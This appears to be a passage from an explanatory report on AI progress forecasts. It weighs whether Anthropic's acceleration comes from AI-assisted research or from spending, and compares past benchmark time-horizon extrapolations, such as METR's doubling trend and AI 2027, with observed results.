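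AI is now one of the inputs to AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated that the company's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain. Infobae reports that the public cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would steepen its own trend line without speeding up progress at the frontier.

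The forecast depends on what caused the acceleration. If spending caused it, progress will slow again when investors cut back, whereas AI assistance would tend to sustain the faster pace. Plotting capability against training computation as well as against years would help distinguish these explanations. If the models stay on their old trend line in the second graph, extra computation explains the faster progress by year. If they rise above it, better methods must be contributing, though the graph would not show whether people or machines found them.

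### How extrapolations have fared

Published extrapolations of benchmark results have mostly been too low. The seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025 implied 2.4-fold growth over the next nine months. METR (2026) put the actual growth at about sixfold, which the original trend would have taken about 18 months to reach. The *Rosetta Stone* paper fitted a line to its index as of September 2024 and found that it also slightly underestimated the following year's growth. The paper chose that date as a hard test because the first reasoning models were about to appear.

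A more recent forecast, based on data up to April 2026, failed within months. It expected the time horizon of models that must answer immediately, without writing out a chain of thought (CoT), to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

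| Forecast | Made with data up to | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | March 2025 | 2.4-fold growth in nine months | About sixfold |
| Horizon without written reasoning | April 2026 | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |
| Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench | October 2025 | November 2026 | Probably July 2026 |
| AI 2027, fast scenario | 2025 | Tasks lasting months by late 2026 | About a working week |

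These few cases are not a random sample, because a forecast that fails dramatically attracts more attention than one that comes roughly true. Even so, their errors were in the opposite direction from those in Legg's forecasts of supercomputer speed.

The last row is also an overestimate. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projected faster-than-exponential growth. But thezvi calculates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic several months earlier than the scenario projected. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

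Forecasts look least accurate when people read benchmark horizons as the length of real jobs. Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks in their own research. He estimates that the systems complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extending METR's trend with recent capability scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times these estimates, respectively, and AI 2027 gives lengths more than 100 times the estimates.

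Part of this gap comes from METR's slow baseliners. If experts are ten times as fast, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. The rest may reflect the messiness of real work. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, the horizon on real tasks would trail the benchmark horizon by five doublings, or about 22 months at the pace since 2023. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. In that case, shifting METR's line by a fixed delay will not forecast real work, and the forecaster needs a separate trend fitted to real tasks.
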